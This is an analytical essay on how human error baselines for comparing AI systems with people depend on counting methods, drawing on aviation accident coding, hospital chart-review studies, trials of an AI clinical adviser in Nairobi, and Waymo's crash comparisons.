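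An investigator's method can influence the result before a coder reads the report. *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, by Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel, examined eight accident investigation manuals. All eight assumed a complex linear model of accidents, in which several causes combine along a path to the accident. The paper argues that the causes investigators find reflect such assumptions, and that organisations then typically try to fix those causes.

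HFACS has assumptions too. *Evaluation of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (Inglis, Smithson and colleagues, 2010), written for Australia's transport accident investigators, describes it as based on a chain-of-events theory. The categories in the 2000 version all describe shortcomings of crews, supervisors or organisations, so a badly designed instrument can be recorded only as a failure by the people who chose or paid for it. A coder who uses this version will find human failure in every accident that fits the scheme. The method affects which facts investigators pursue and what they call them, but it doesn't make the findings arbitrary, since the Everglades aircraft would have been descending unnoticed whichever manual they used.

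The best defence of a common scheme is that it lets researchers compare trends even if its categories are imperfect. Wiegmann and Shappell complain that without one, safety researchers follow fashion. Their coding suggested that the share of accidents involving poor crew coordination had stayed roughly constant over seven years, although the FAA and the industry had invested heavily in training to improve it. A scheme that overstates coordination failures by the same proportion every year could still reveal this lack of progress.

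The defence works only if the bias stays the same. Wiegmann and Shappell also found that violations rose from 6 per cent of accidents in 1990 to 46 per cent in 1996. With an average of only 17 accidents a year, a few different coding decisions could change such a trend considerably. O'Connor warns that tracking trends requires coders to be both reliable and accurate. Coding schemes also change. The US Air Force stopped coding its less serious ground accidents in October 2015 because, according to Burnham, the military version of HFACS was unreliable. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (DoD HFACS) version 8.0* (2022) revised the scheme further. After such a revision, the share of accidents attributed to human error may change even if pilots fly as before.

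A pilot error percentage used as a human baseline for an AI agent depends on how causes were counted, and no general conversion factor can translate between counting methods. Suppose one airline has ten accidents, each with one pilot error and one equipment failure. Another has five accidents caused only by pilot error and five caused only by equipment failure. Pilot error makes up 50 per cent of the causes at both airlines, but it plays a part in 100 per cent of accidents at the first and 50 per cent at the second. An analyst who has only the published share of causes cannot work out the share of accidents that involved pilot error. To move a human percentage from one coding scheme to another, the analyst has to recode the accident files, and must code the agent's accidents by the same rules before comparing the two.

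## Hospital reviewers, from preventable deaths to trials of AI advice

Aviation researchers can work from official accident reports, but most hospital deaths have no such report. US death certificates are little help because, as Makary and Daniel point out in *Medical error* (2016), whoever fills one in must choose a cause from an international list of diseases, and very few of its codes suggest a mistake in treatment. Researchers therefore estimate how many patients die from errors by asking physicians to read the charts of patients who died.

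The reviewer looks for an adverse event, an injury caused by medical care rather than the illness. If they find one, they judge whether better care would have prevented it and whether it contributed to the death. The reviewer knows from the start that the patient died, and the main evidence is a chart written by the staff whose care is under review.

### Why estimates range from 7,000 to 250,000 deaths a year

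In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, estimated that errors killed 44,000 to 98,000 hospital patients a year. It scaled up two older studies rather than reviewing charts itself. Makary and Daniel later put the number at 251,454, which would make medical error the third most common cause of death in the country. Rodwin and colleagues (2020) pooled studies of hospital deaths and estimated about 22,000. About 7,150 of those patients would otherwise have had more than three months to live, according to Medical Xpress (2020).

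| Estimate | US deaths a year | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Institute of Medicine | 44,000 to 98,000 | Admissions in New York (1984) and in Utah and Colorado (1992) |
| Makary and Daniel | 251,454 | Admissions in four later studies |
| Rodwin and colleagues, all preventable deaths | about 22,000 | Hospital deaths |
| Rodwin and colleagues, more than three months to live | about 7,150 | Hospital deaths |

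Makary and Daniel averaged the rates of preventable deaths per admission from their four studies to get 0.71 per cent, then multiplied by 35.4 million admissions. One study used the records of 37 million Medicare patients and counted every death it linked to an adverse event as preventable. The other three found only 35 deaths linked to adverse events in total, and reviewers considered about 23 of them preventable. In the smallest study, nine of 795 patients at three specialist hospitals died from adverse events, and each of those deaths becomes about 44,000 when scaled up to the whole country.

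The result is hard to reconcile with studies that start from deaths. Roughly 700,000 people a year die in US hospitals, so 251,454 would be more than a third of them. *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital* (Kobewka, van Walraven and colleagues, 2017) reports that earlier estimates of the potentially preventable share ranged from 6 to 27 per cent. A note on Makary and Daniel from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality cites a British study that found only 3.6 per cent of hospital deaths were potentially avoidable.

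Estimates also depend on what reviewers mean by "preventable". Makary and Daniel recount that an investigator in the New York study later argued that 78 per cent of 180,000 deaths from medical care were preventable, not the study's 51 per cent. That change raises the number of preventable deaths from about 92,000 to 140,000, while the number of deaths from medical care stays the same. *How many deaths are due to medical error?* checked the Institute of Medicine's sources and confirmed the rate of adverse events, at 2.9 to 3.7 per cent of admissions. But the original studies had not defined a preventable event or formally tested whether reviewers agreed on one.

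Makary and Daniel believe that even their figure is too low, because charts omit some errors and the studies covered only hospital inpatients. They describe a young woman who died of internal bleeding after a needle grazed her liver during a heart procedure she may not have needed. Her death certificate listed the cause as cardiovascular. The autopsy revealed the injury, but a reviewer with only the chart might have missed it. The case is a good reason to think chart reviews miss some errors, but it doesn't support any particular total.

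### The same care with a worse outcome

Reviewers of hospital deaths see only the worst outcomes. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) tested how much the outcome affects judgments of care, using 112 practising anaesthetists. They took 21 real cases in which a patient had been harmed under anaesthesia. For each case they wrote a second version, identical except that a temporary injury became permanent or a permanent injury became temporary.

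Caplan and colleagues randomly divided the cases into two sets so that no anaesthetist saw both versions of a case. They did not tell the anaesthetists the purpose of the study. The anaesthetists rated the care in each case as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge. In 15 of the 21 pairs, they were significantly less likely to rate the care as appropriate when the injury was permanent. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change raised it by 28 points.

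The founding experiments on hindsight and outcome bias mostly used students, whereas the anaesthetists were specialists judging their own field. Every case involved some injury, however, so the experiment can't show how they would have rated the same care if nothing had gone wrong. *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit* tested this more directly, by giving 191 doctors, mostly emergency physicians, four cases that ended badly, ended well or had no stated ending. In three of the cases, doctors rated the care significantly lower after a bad ending. The exception was a headache case that the researchers had written as an example of excellent care. Outcomes may affect ratings most when the quality of the care is debatable, though one case is weak evidence for that.

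A preventable death rate based on chart review therefore probably includes some deaths after care that the same reviewers would have accepted if the patient had lived. If a hospital counted an AI system's errors by checking a random sample of its recommendations, most of them for patients who recovered, the reviewers would judge the AI more leniently than reviewers in the death studies judged physicians.

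### When reviewers disagree

Physicians agree fairly well on whether care injured a patient but much less on whether the injury was preventable. *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible* found this pattern when a hospital committee assessed the same deaths twice. The committee also found more adverse events in the same records the second time.

Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer studied how such disagreement affects the estimated death toll in *Estimating hospital deaths due to medical errors* (2001). According to *Errors in the report on medical errors?* (2001), 14 internists carried out 383 reviews of 111 deaths at seven US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals. The study left out terminally ill patients receiving only comfort care. Reviewers rated on a five-point scale whether optimal care could have prevented each death. They also estimated, from 0 to 100 per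 cent, the chance that the patient would have left hospital alive or lived at least three more months.

The table gives the results per 1,000 deaths.

| What is counted | Per 1,000 deaths |
|---|---|
| Deaths rated at least possibly preventable | 227 |
| Deaths rated probably or definitely preventable | 60 |
| Patients expected to leave hospital alive with optimal care | 60 |
| Patients expected to live three months or more in good cognitive health, after adjusting for reviewer disagreement | 5 |

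KFF Health News' *JAMA Report Says IOM Medical Errors Study Overestimated Number of Deadly Mistakes* notes that the first two results were similar to those of other studies, so Hayward and Hofer's reviewers were not unusually lenient. The much lower figure at the bottom comes from how the researchers analyzed the ratings.

They first replaced labels with probabilities. A death counts as "possibly preventable" even if better care would have given the patient only a 10 per cent chance of survival. Ten such deaths count as ten possibly preventable deaths, but better care would be expected to save only one of those patients. The chance of leaving hospital alive with better care averaged 6.0 per cent across all the deaths, which gives the 60 in the third row.

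Next they adjusted for disagreement between reviewers. Reliability was only 0.34 for two reviewers, where 1 is perfect. Most ratings were low and a few were very high, so a single reviewer could strongly affect an average. Suppose four of five physicians reading the same chart put the patient's chance of survival at 2 per cent, and the fifth puts it at 70 per cent. The average is nearly 16 per cent, although four of the five think the death was almost inevitable. If the fifth physician had been the only reviewer, the death would have been classed as probably preventable. The adjustment reduced the influence of such isolated ratings.

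Finally, they counted only patients who would have lived at least three months in good cognitive health. Many patients who die in hospital are so ill that they would have died soon anyway. This restriction and the adjustment for disagreement reduced the estimate from 6.0 to 0.5 per cent of deaths, or about one patient in 10,000 admissions.

Disagreement among reviewers matters so much because preventable deaths are rare. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 deaths are truly preventable, and that reviewers recognise 18 of them but wrongly blame the care in 5 per cent of the other 980. They will report 67 preventable deaths, 49 of them by mistake. In *Ranking hospitals on avoidable death rates derived from retrospective case record review*, Abel and Lyratzopoulos (2015) doubted that a reviewer can tell whether any one death was avoidable, and opposed a British government plan to rank hospitals by avoidable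 death rates drawn from such reviews.

APSF (2001), the newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, objected that Hayward and Hofer's sample was small and that few of the deaths had several reviews. It also said that counting an error for less because the patient was going to die anyway was "ethically indefensible". Hayward and Hofer had made much the same ethical point, but newspapers still used their percentages to announce that the true toll was 5,000 to 15,000. The objection about sample size is fair, but *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals* (Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues, 2016) reported a similar result: after adjustment for inconsistent reviewers, less than 1 per cent of deaths were probably or definitely preventable.

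The same charts in Hayward and Hofer's study could give a human baseline of 22.7 per cent or 0.5 per cent, a 45-fold difference. If an AI system's errors contributed to 2 per cent of a hospital's deaths, the system would look eleven times as safe as physicians by the first figure and four times as dangerous by the second.

### An AI adviser in Nairobi

A trial can avoid this choice by measuring its own human baseline. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied an AI adviser at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. OpenAI funded the study and helped run it. The adviser, AI Consult, used OpenAI's GPT-4o, which newer models have since surpassed. It checked the record as the clinician typed and showed a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians had to acknowledge a red alert but could then ignore it, and they made every decision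 themselves. The study therefore compares clinicians who had AI advice with clinicians who did not.

Penda randomly gave half the clinicians at each of 15 clinics access to the tool. The 57 clinicians with access handled 20,589 visits, and the 49 without it handled 18,990. Korom and colleagues excluded 1,166 visits in which a patient saw clinicians from both groups. They treated the first month as a practice period and based their main results on visits from 1 March to 18 April 2025.

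A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated a random sample of 5,666 visits. For each visit they saw the patient's history, test results, diagnosis and treatment plan, as the clinician had recorded them. They did not know which clinicians had the tool, or that the study concerned AI. They also didn't see what happened to the patient afterwards, which removed the main source of hindsight and outcome bias. They scored four parts of each visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error.

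The error rates below follow from the published reductions and the number of visits needed to avoid one error.

| Part of the visit | Errors without AI | Errors with AI | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

The 57 per cent in this table is too unreliable to show that human clinicians get the treatment wrong in most visits, though a company selling an AI doctor could cite it that way. Two physicians independently rated 1,387 of the visits, and their kappa on whether there was an error was only 0.22 for treatment. The highest kappa was 0.29, for tests. A stricter or more lenient panel could have produced a very different rate.

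### What a shared blind panel cancels

The comparison between the two groups is more trustworthy than either group's error rate. A physician who objects to every antibiotic prescription will do so in both groups, and cannot be harsher on one group without knowing which is which. In terms of the distortion factor, blinding leads reviewers to charge about the same share of events in both groups.

This protects the direction of the result better than its size, because reviewers also report errors where there are none. Suppose clinicians make errors in 200 of 1,000 visits without AI and 100 of 1,000 with it, and a panel recognises 80 per cent of the real errors but wrongly faults 25 per cent of the error-free visits. The panel would report 360 errors without AI (160 real and 200 false) and 305 with it (80 real and 225 false), a reduction of 15 per cent when the true reduction is 50 per cent.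 If the Nairobi panel made mistakes of this kind, AI Consult prevented a larger share of errors than the table shows.

Differences in the notes could have pushed the result the other way. The panel judged care only from clinicians' notes, and AI Consult prompted clinicians to write more. By the end of the study, the median note was about 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it. Suppose clinicians in both groups ask 90 per cent of patients about allergies, but record the answer in 60 per cent of visits without AI and 80 per cent with it. A blind panel would find that AI had halved the number of missing allergy checks, though care was the same in both groups.

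The largest reduction in errors in Nairobi was in history-taking, where the panel could most easily mistake a fuller note for a better examination. But better notes probably don't explain all of the improvement, because the panel also found fewer wrong prescriptions in the AI group, and a prescription goes into the record however good the note is. Clinicians with the tool also spent longer on each visit (a median of 16.4 minutes, against 13.0 for those without it), so they may have examined patients more thoroughly as well as typed more.

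A judge that shares the adviser's preferences creates a similar problem. Korom and colleagues found a 13 per cent reduction in treatment errors when physicians rated the visits, but 19 and 22 per cent when two other OpenAI models did. They acknowledge that the difference may have arisen because the clinicians had already revised their notes to meet a language model's criteria. However, the models' ratings were not arbitrary, since they matched the physicians' ratings more closely than the physicians' ratings matched one another.

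The study provided little evidence about patient outcomes, which would settle the matter. Eight days after the visit, 3.8 per cent of patients in the AI group and 4.3 per cent in the other said they were not feeling better, a difference that chance could easily explain. About 60 per cent of patients gave no answer. Patients' behaviour is also a doubtful guide to quality, since those given inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9 per cent) than those given only appropriate ones (12.3 per cent).

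For the most serious cases, the study went back to reviewing records with the outcome known. Staff filed 12 safety reports, five from the group without AI and seven from the group with it, and each group had one death. The tool had generated alerts in both groups, but nobody saw them in the group without AI. Reviewers concluded that the tool's advice had caused no harm and that following it might have prevented both deaths, because it had produced red alerts each time. But about 40 per cent of all visits in the group without AI ended with a red alert outstanding, so a red alert before a death is weak evidence that the tool had detected the danger, unless its advice was much more specific than usual.

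### A trial that followed the patients

A second trial at Penda used almost the same tool but made patient outcomes its main measure. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinicians and followed their patients for 14 days. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, and OpenAI had no role in its design or analysis. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis. Two physicians from a panel of six judged each reported event without knowing the clinician's group.

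Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2 per cent) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0 per cent) in the group without AI. The groups were unevenly spread across the clinics, and one clinic contributed 585 patients without AI and 90 with it. After Agweyu and colleagues adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with AI, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. They had designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

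The same panel also rated the notes from 2,000 visits, and the AI group did clearly better. Its odds of a higher rating were about 70 per cent greater for both diagnosis and treatment plan. The University of Birmingham's press release, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, puts this result in its headline. But clinicians could copy the tool's suggestions into their notes, so the panel may sometimes have been grading the AI's own words. Checks that depended less on the wording of notes, such as whether patients with fever received the right antibiotics or whether clinicians treated newly found high blood pressure, showed no clear improvement, though some of them involved few patients. The AI probably improved the notes more than it improved care, but a modest benefit to patients is possible.

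Another part of the trial shows why a fair comparison needs a shared test. The panel reviewed 1,000 of the AI's red alerts and found 4 per cent of them unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. It then judged whether clinicians had been right to follow or disregard each alert, and found 72 per cent of the clinicians' decisions unjustified. These figures can't serve as error rates for the AI and for clinicians, because the panel judged the AI on its advice and the clinicians on their responses to that advice. The panel could also already see the AI's answer when it judged the clinicians.

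### Physicians and language models on the same cases

Researchers can also give physicians and AI models the same cases and mark both by the same rules. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) uses 100 cases based on questions that primary care physicians had sent to specialists. It lists 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a blood test or starting a drug, and three physicians rated the benefit or harm of each. A response could lose marks for recommending a harmful action or omitting a necessary one.

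Models' recommendations could have caused severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 per cent of cases, compared with 37 per cent for doing nothing. Omissions made up more than 80 per cent of the severe errors. Wu and colleagues then gave the cases to 101 US physicians, who each answered six, with and without AI. Physicians scored higher with access to AI, but still lower than many of the AI systems alone.

Because the raters had judged the actions in advance, they could not favour either side's answers. An automated grader matched the answers to the list, and it agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another (kappa of about 0.8). Agreement was far better than in Nairobi, but the task was easier because it only required checking whether an answer contained a given action, not judging whether the care was good.

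Some of the remaining flaws probably favour the models. The grader often counted an action as missing if the answer implied it without stating it. A physician who writes "treat as usual for a urinary infection" may lose marks that a model earns by spelling out every step, because physicians have less time to write and more reason to assume that a colleague will understand. Wu and colleagues say that such strictness would affect all the systems they evaluated in the same way, but this may be true only of the models. Eight language models also generated the original list of actions that the specialists rated, so a good idea that occurred only to a physician might have earned nothing.

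The ranking can also depend on whether unnecessary care counts as an error. Wu and colleagues told their raters to consider only medical harm to the patient, so they often gave no harm rating to actions that only wasted money or a specialist's time. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) compared physicians with models on whether patients should treat themselves at home, see a doctor or receive medical resources, and it measured needless escalation separately. Most models were about as accurate as physicians on the basic cases. However, physicians had low rates of both harm and needless escalation, while most models escalated more often than physicians did. A model that sends every doubtful case to a clinic will seldom be blamed for an omission, so it will look safer than a physician if unnecessary visits aren't counted.

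## Waymo's crash record against human drivers

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, compares its cars with a human crash rate that its researchers assemble from police files. Nobody has compared driverless cars with human drivers in a trial like those in Nairobi. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* calls the human crash rate the tricky part, because Waymo knows how often its own cars have crashed but people don't report every crash.

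By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. The company's results include every crash of each kind, regardless of who was to blame.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

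Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) quotes Waymo's claim that its robotaxis are "more than 10 times safer" than the average human driver. This is true of serious injuries, where the human rate is about 19 times Waymo's, but for all injuries combined it is only 5.6 times. The serious-injury figure is based on only about three Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58.

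### Two kinds of crash report

Waymo takes its crash count from the reports that companies file under the Standing General Order, which NHTSA issued in 2021. The order originally covered any crash on a public road that caused, or allegedly caused, an injury or any amount of damage, if the automation was on at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash. According to Teoh and colleagues, NHTSA wanted the reports mainly to identify defects and order recalls.

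Data on human drivers' crashes come from police files. Drivers generally have to report a crash only if it injures someone or causes damage above a threshold, which is $1,000 in California and Texas and $300 in Arizona. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that many drivers don't report even these crashes, sometimes because they fear higher insurance premiums. NHTSA estimates that 60 per cent of damage-only crashes and 32 per cent of injury crashes are never reported to the police.

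A robotaxi's sensors detect almost every contact, and its operator risks trouble with the regulator for leaving one out. If the company reports everything, an uncorrected comparison with human drivers would overstate robotaxis' relative crash rate by a factor of about 1.5 for injury crashes (1 ÷ 0.68) and 2.5 for damage-only crashes (1 ÷ 0.40).

The gap is even larger for minor contacts. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) cites a study that recorded human-driven cars in San Francisco, most of them used for ride-hailing. The study found 64.9 crashes per million miles, compared with 5.86 in police records for the city's drivers. Ride-hail drivers may crash more often than others, but that probably doesn't explain the whole elevenfold difference. Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, compared the company's minor collisions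 with several human benchmarks and called the results inconclusive.

NHTSA changed its crash-reporting order in June 2025. Companies must now report a crash without injuries if it causes more than $1,000 of damage. Below that amount, they must report it only if no other vehicle was involved or if the automated car struck something. Suppose robotaxis have 100 scrapes with other cars, each causing less than $1,000 of damage, and the robotaxi strikes the other car in 20 of them. Under the old rule, a company would report all 100, and the robotaxi would be the striking car in 20 per cent of them. Under the new rule, it would report only those 20, so the robotaxi would be the striking car in every reported scrape. Waymo (2025) stopped comparing its damage-only crashes with human ones after the change, because no data on human drivers are collected under the same rule.

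The order also does not require companies to report how far their cars drive. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that such reports are useful for monitoring incidents but cannot support comparisons without a measure of exposure. According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that publishes its driverless mileage. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate the other companies' crash rates, and Waymo's record is not evidence that those companies' cars are safe.

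### How Waymo builds its human benchmark

Waymo begins with police-reported crashes and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. It keeps only the data for passenger vehicles on surface streets, because its cars have driven few miles on freeways.

It then counts vehicles in crashes rather than crashes. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. Together they have driven 200 miles and had one crash, but each has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi that hits somebody else's car after 100 miles has the same crash rate as each of those drivers. If researchers counted one human crash per 200 miles and one robotaxi crash per 100, the robotaxi would look twice as dangerous. A typical US crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so this mistake would reduce the national human rate from 3.3 to 1.9 per million miles.

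Waymo leaves out crashes in which its car was legally parked or nothing touched it, because police files do not include such vehicles either. This shared convention could still favour robotaxis if they cause more collisions between other vehicles than human drivers do. For example, if a robotaxi stops suddenly and the car behind swerves around it and hits a third car, Waymo's rate would not include the robotaxi. A human rate would also leave out a human-driven car that stopped in the same way.

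Waymo then adjusts the human benchmark for where its cars drive. Suppose drivers have six injury crashes per million miles in a city's centre and two in its suburbs. If people do a quarter of their driving in the centre, their average rate is three. A taxi fleet that does half its driving there should be compared with a rate of four. Waymo makes this correction using map cells of about half a square mile. In data to July 2024, it raised the human injury benchmark by 29 per cent, from 2.97 to 3.84 per million miles. The correction is reasonable, because ride-hail trips cluster in dense areas where people crash more often. Waymo cannot do the same for time of day, because the mileage data are annual averages.

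Last comes the underreporting adjustment, which raises a recorded count to allow for crashes that never reached the police:

adjusted rate = recorded rate ÷ (1 − share unreported)

Waymo uses NHTSA's estimate that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported, so it divides the recorded rate by 0.68. This "32 per cent adjustment" raises the human rate by 47 per cent. Multiplying the adjusted rate of 3.77 by 0.68 gives a recorded rate of about 2.56. The table shows how much Waymo's result depends on this adjustment and on the weighting. The last row assumes that the weighting still raises the benchmark by 29 per cent.

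| Human injury benchmark | Crashes per million miles | Waymo's reduction |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 3.77 | 82% |
| Without the underreporting adjustment | 2.56 | 74% |
| Without the adjustment or the weighting | 1.99 | 66% |

The adjustment has a larger effect on the number of crashes prevented. Waymo says its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Without the adjustment, the estimate drops to about 510.

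The comparison would be unfair to Waymo without the adjustment, because Waymo's count includes injuries that nobody reported to the police. But the 32 per cent is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that underreporting may differ between cities. If half of all injury crashes went unreported where Waymo operates, the human rate would be 5.1 and the reduction 87 per cent. Waymo's rate is well below the human rate at any plausible level of underreporting.

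Waymo makes no such adjustment for airbag deployments or serious injuries. Its rate of airbag crashes is still 82 per cent lower than that of human drivers, so the adjustment alone cannot explain the company's good results.

### Whether a reasonable person would have called the police

Teoh and colleagues, who work for IIHS, accounted for underreporting by removing minor incidents from the robotaxi count rather than adding unreported crashes to the human count.

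The analysis began with 1,692 reports from 2021 to 2024, which described only 977 separate incidents because companies often file several reports about one crash. It excluded about a quarter of these incidents because the car was not on a public road, the automation was off or there was no real crash. In one excluded incident, a car scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot.

For the remaining 736 incidents, the three authors read the companies' written accounts and judged whether a reasonable person in an ordinary car would have reported the incident to the police, answering "yes", "maybe" or "no". They always answered "yes" if an airbag had deployed. They judged a police report unlikely if someone complained of pain but then left the scene. They did not rely on towing alone, because a light knock to a sensor can disable a driverless car. If at least two authors gave the same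 answer, they used it, and they discussed the cases where all three differed.

Waymo's driverless cars had 372 of the incidents over about 50 million miles. Teoh and colleagues answered "yes" for 25, "maybe" for 39 and "no" for 308. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 police-reported crash involvements per million miles on comparable roads. Teoh and colleagues counted both the "yes" and "maybe" cases, and the other two rows below are calculated from their data.

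| Waymo incidents counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" only | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |
| "Yes" and "maybe" | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| All driverless incidents | 372 | 7.45 | 83% higher |

Counting all 372 incidents is unfair because the human rate leaves out most similar incidents. In about 41 per cent of the collisions Waymo has reported, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than one mile per hour. Few people would call the police after such a bump, and the police might not write a report if called.

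The rule therefore decides whether Waymo looks better or worse than people. But Waymo's rate would match the human rate only at about 203 incidents, and to reach that number, 139 of the 308 rejections, or 45 per cent, would have to be wrong.

Teoh and colleagues checked their judgements against signs of police involvement, such as a note that officers were investigating. These appeared in 16 per cent of "no" cases, 42 per cent of "maybe" cases and 68 per cent of "yes" cases. Applying these percentages to the 736 incidents gives about 180 with police involvement, more than the 159 they judged reportable. This suggests that their method undercounts the robotaxi crashes that reach the police, although they conclude that it probably overcounts them. If the same percentages hold for Waymo's driverless cars, about 83 of their incidents involved the police, which would put Waymo's rate 59 per cent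 below that of human drivers. But police may take more interest in a robotaxi than in an ordinary car, so this could overstate Waymo's rate.

A stricter reading of the same rule gives a similar result. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to apply a written version of the rule to the companies' accounts. On a sample restricted to match the IIHS study, the model classified 26.8 per cent of incidents as reportable, compared with 21.6 per cent in the IIHS study. If Waymo's 64 cases rose in the same proportion, its rate would be about 61 per cent below the human rate.

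Jang's work also shows a weakness in relying on companies' written accounts. When other fields in the report listed a police agency, the model classified 47 per cent of incidents as not reportable, nearly always because the written account didn't mention the police. The model's answer also changed about 18 per cent of the time when Jang added or changed details that should have had no effect under the rule.

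### Two injury rates for San Francisco

The two studies have very different human baselines for San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues found 1.27 injury involvements per million miles, while Waymo's benchmark is 6.71. The figures in the last column below don't include Waymo's underreporting adjustment.

| Human injury rate | Teoh and colleagues | Waymo | Waymo, unadjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.95 | 1.33 |
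| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.49 | 1.69 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 3.25 | 2.21 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 6.71 | 4.56 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the adjustment explains nearly all the difference. The close match is partly coincidence, since Waymo also weights its figures towards the streets it serves. In San Francisco, the unadjusted figure is still 3.6 times as high.

Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the choice of area. During the IIHS study period, Waymo's driverless cars stayed roughly within San Francisco County. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urbanised area, which includes Oakland. Kusano and colleagues used a benchmark for the county alone, which was 3.98 police-recorded injury involvements per million miles in 2022. Drivers covered 862 million miles on surface streets in the county that year, and 8,221 million in the whole area. These figures suggest that the county had about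 10 per cent of the area's miles but 30 per cent of its injury involvements, which would leave a rate of only about 1.1 per million miles in the rest of the area.

Waymo's weighting towards busy districts and more recent data could explain the rise from 3.98 to 4.56. Teoh and colleagues may also have missed some human crashes, because California's files often lack coordinates and they had to match many locations by name. They defend the larger area as a reasonable and easily defined comparison, but the county is the better choice for a fleet that stayed in the city.

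The larger area helps explain why Teoh and colleagues found Waymo's overall crash rate only 35 per cent lower than the human rate in San Francisco, compared with 76 per cent lower in Phoenix. Differences in how police record crashes may also contribute. In the study's human data, 53 per cent of crash involvements in San Francisco were in injury crashes, compared with 29 per cent in Phoenix. Drivers around San Francisco are unlikely to crash so much harder, so police there probably record fewer minor crashes, which lowers the human rate and makes Waymo look worse.

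Waymo cited this underreporting in California as a reason for removing police-reported crashes from its main results page in June 2025. The reason is sound, but the decision also removed a measure on which it had done less well. Kusano and colleagues found that Waymo's rate of police-reported crashes was 55 per cent below the human rate, while its rate of injury crashes was 85 per cent below.

The two studies found nearly the same overall reduction in injury crashes, despite their different baselines. Teoh and colleagues report 0.28 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 1.49 for human drivers, a reduction of 81 per cent. Waymo's own study reports 0.67 and 3.77, a reduction of 82 per cent. Both of its rates are about two and a half times as high because the company counts every alleged injury in its own crashes and raises the human count to match, while Teoh and colleagues leave the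 human count alone and exclude Waymo incidents that they think nobody would have reported.

Mixing the two methods would distort the comparison. Comparing Waymo's figure of 0.67 with the IIHS human rate of 1.49 gives a reduction of only 55 per cent, while comparing the IIHS figure of 0.28 with Waymo's benchmark of 3.77 gives 93 per cent.

The agreement to within one point is partly due to chance. The IIHS figure is based on only 14 injury crashes, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 68 to 89 per cent. Another seven Waymo crashes had an unknown level of injury. Counting all seven as injury crashes lowers the reduction to 72 per cent.

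### Who hit whom

Both studies use involvement rates, which count every crash a vehicle is in, regardless of blame. The share charged is therefore the same for people and robotaxis and cancels out of the distortion factor. The share recorded still affects the factor, which is why a rule about calling the police could move Waymo from 88 per cent below the human rate to 83 per cent above it.

An involvement rate also includes crashes that a robotaxi may help cause without being blamed, which a fault-based rate could leave out. If robotaxis braked abruptly, other drivers might run into them more often, and the police would usually blame the driver behind. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, based on two crashes. Other drivers ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40 per cent less often than into human-driven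 ones, but this was based on 13 crashes and could be due to chance. There is no sign here that abrupt braking is causing extra crashes, though the sample is too small to rule it out.

A fault-based rate would probably make Waymo look better. The authors judged its car to be the main contributor in five of the 64 crashes and possibly in five more. Those ten crashes amount to about 0.20 per million miles. If each human crash has one responsible driver, and there are 1.8 vehicles per crash, the human rate of 4.06 involvements per million miles becomes about 2.26 at-fault crashes. Waymo's rate would then be 91 per cent lower than the human rate, instead of 68 per cent.

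That estimate depends on accounts written by the companies whose cars crashed. In 26 crashes, contact-point data showed that the automated car struck the other vehicle. Jang's language model, given only the written accounts, identified the automated car as the striking vehicle in seven of those crashes, although it was instructed to ignore fault. Human readers may be harder to mislead, but Teoh and colleagues relied on the same kind of account.

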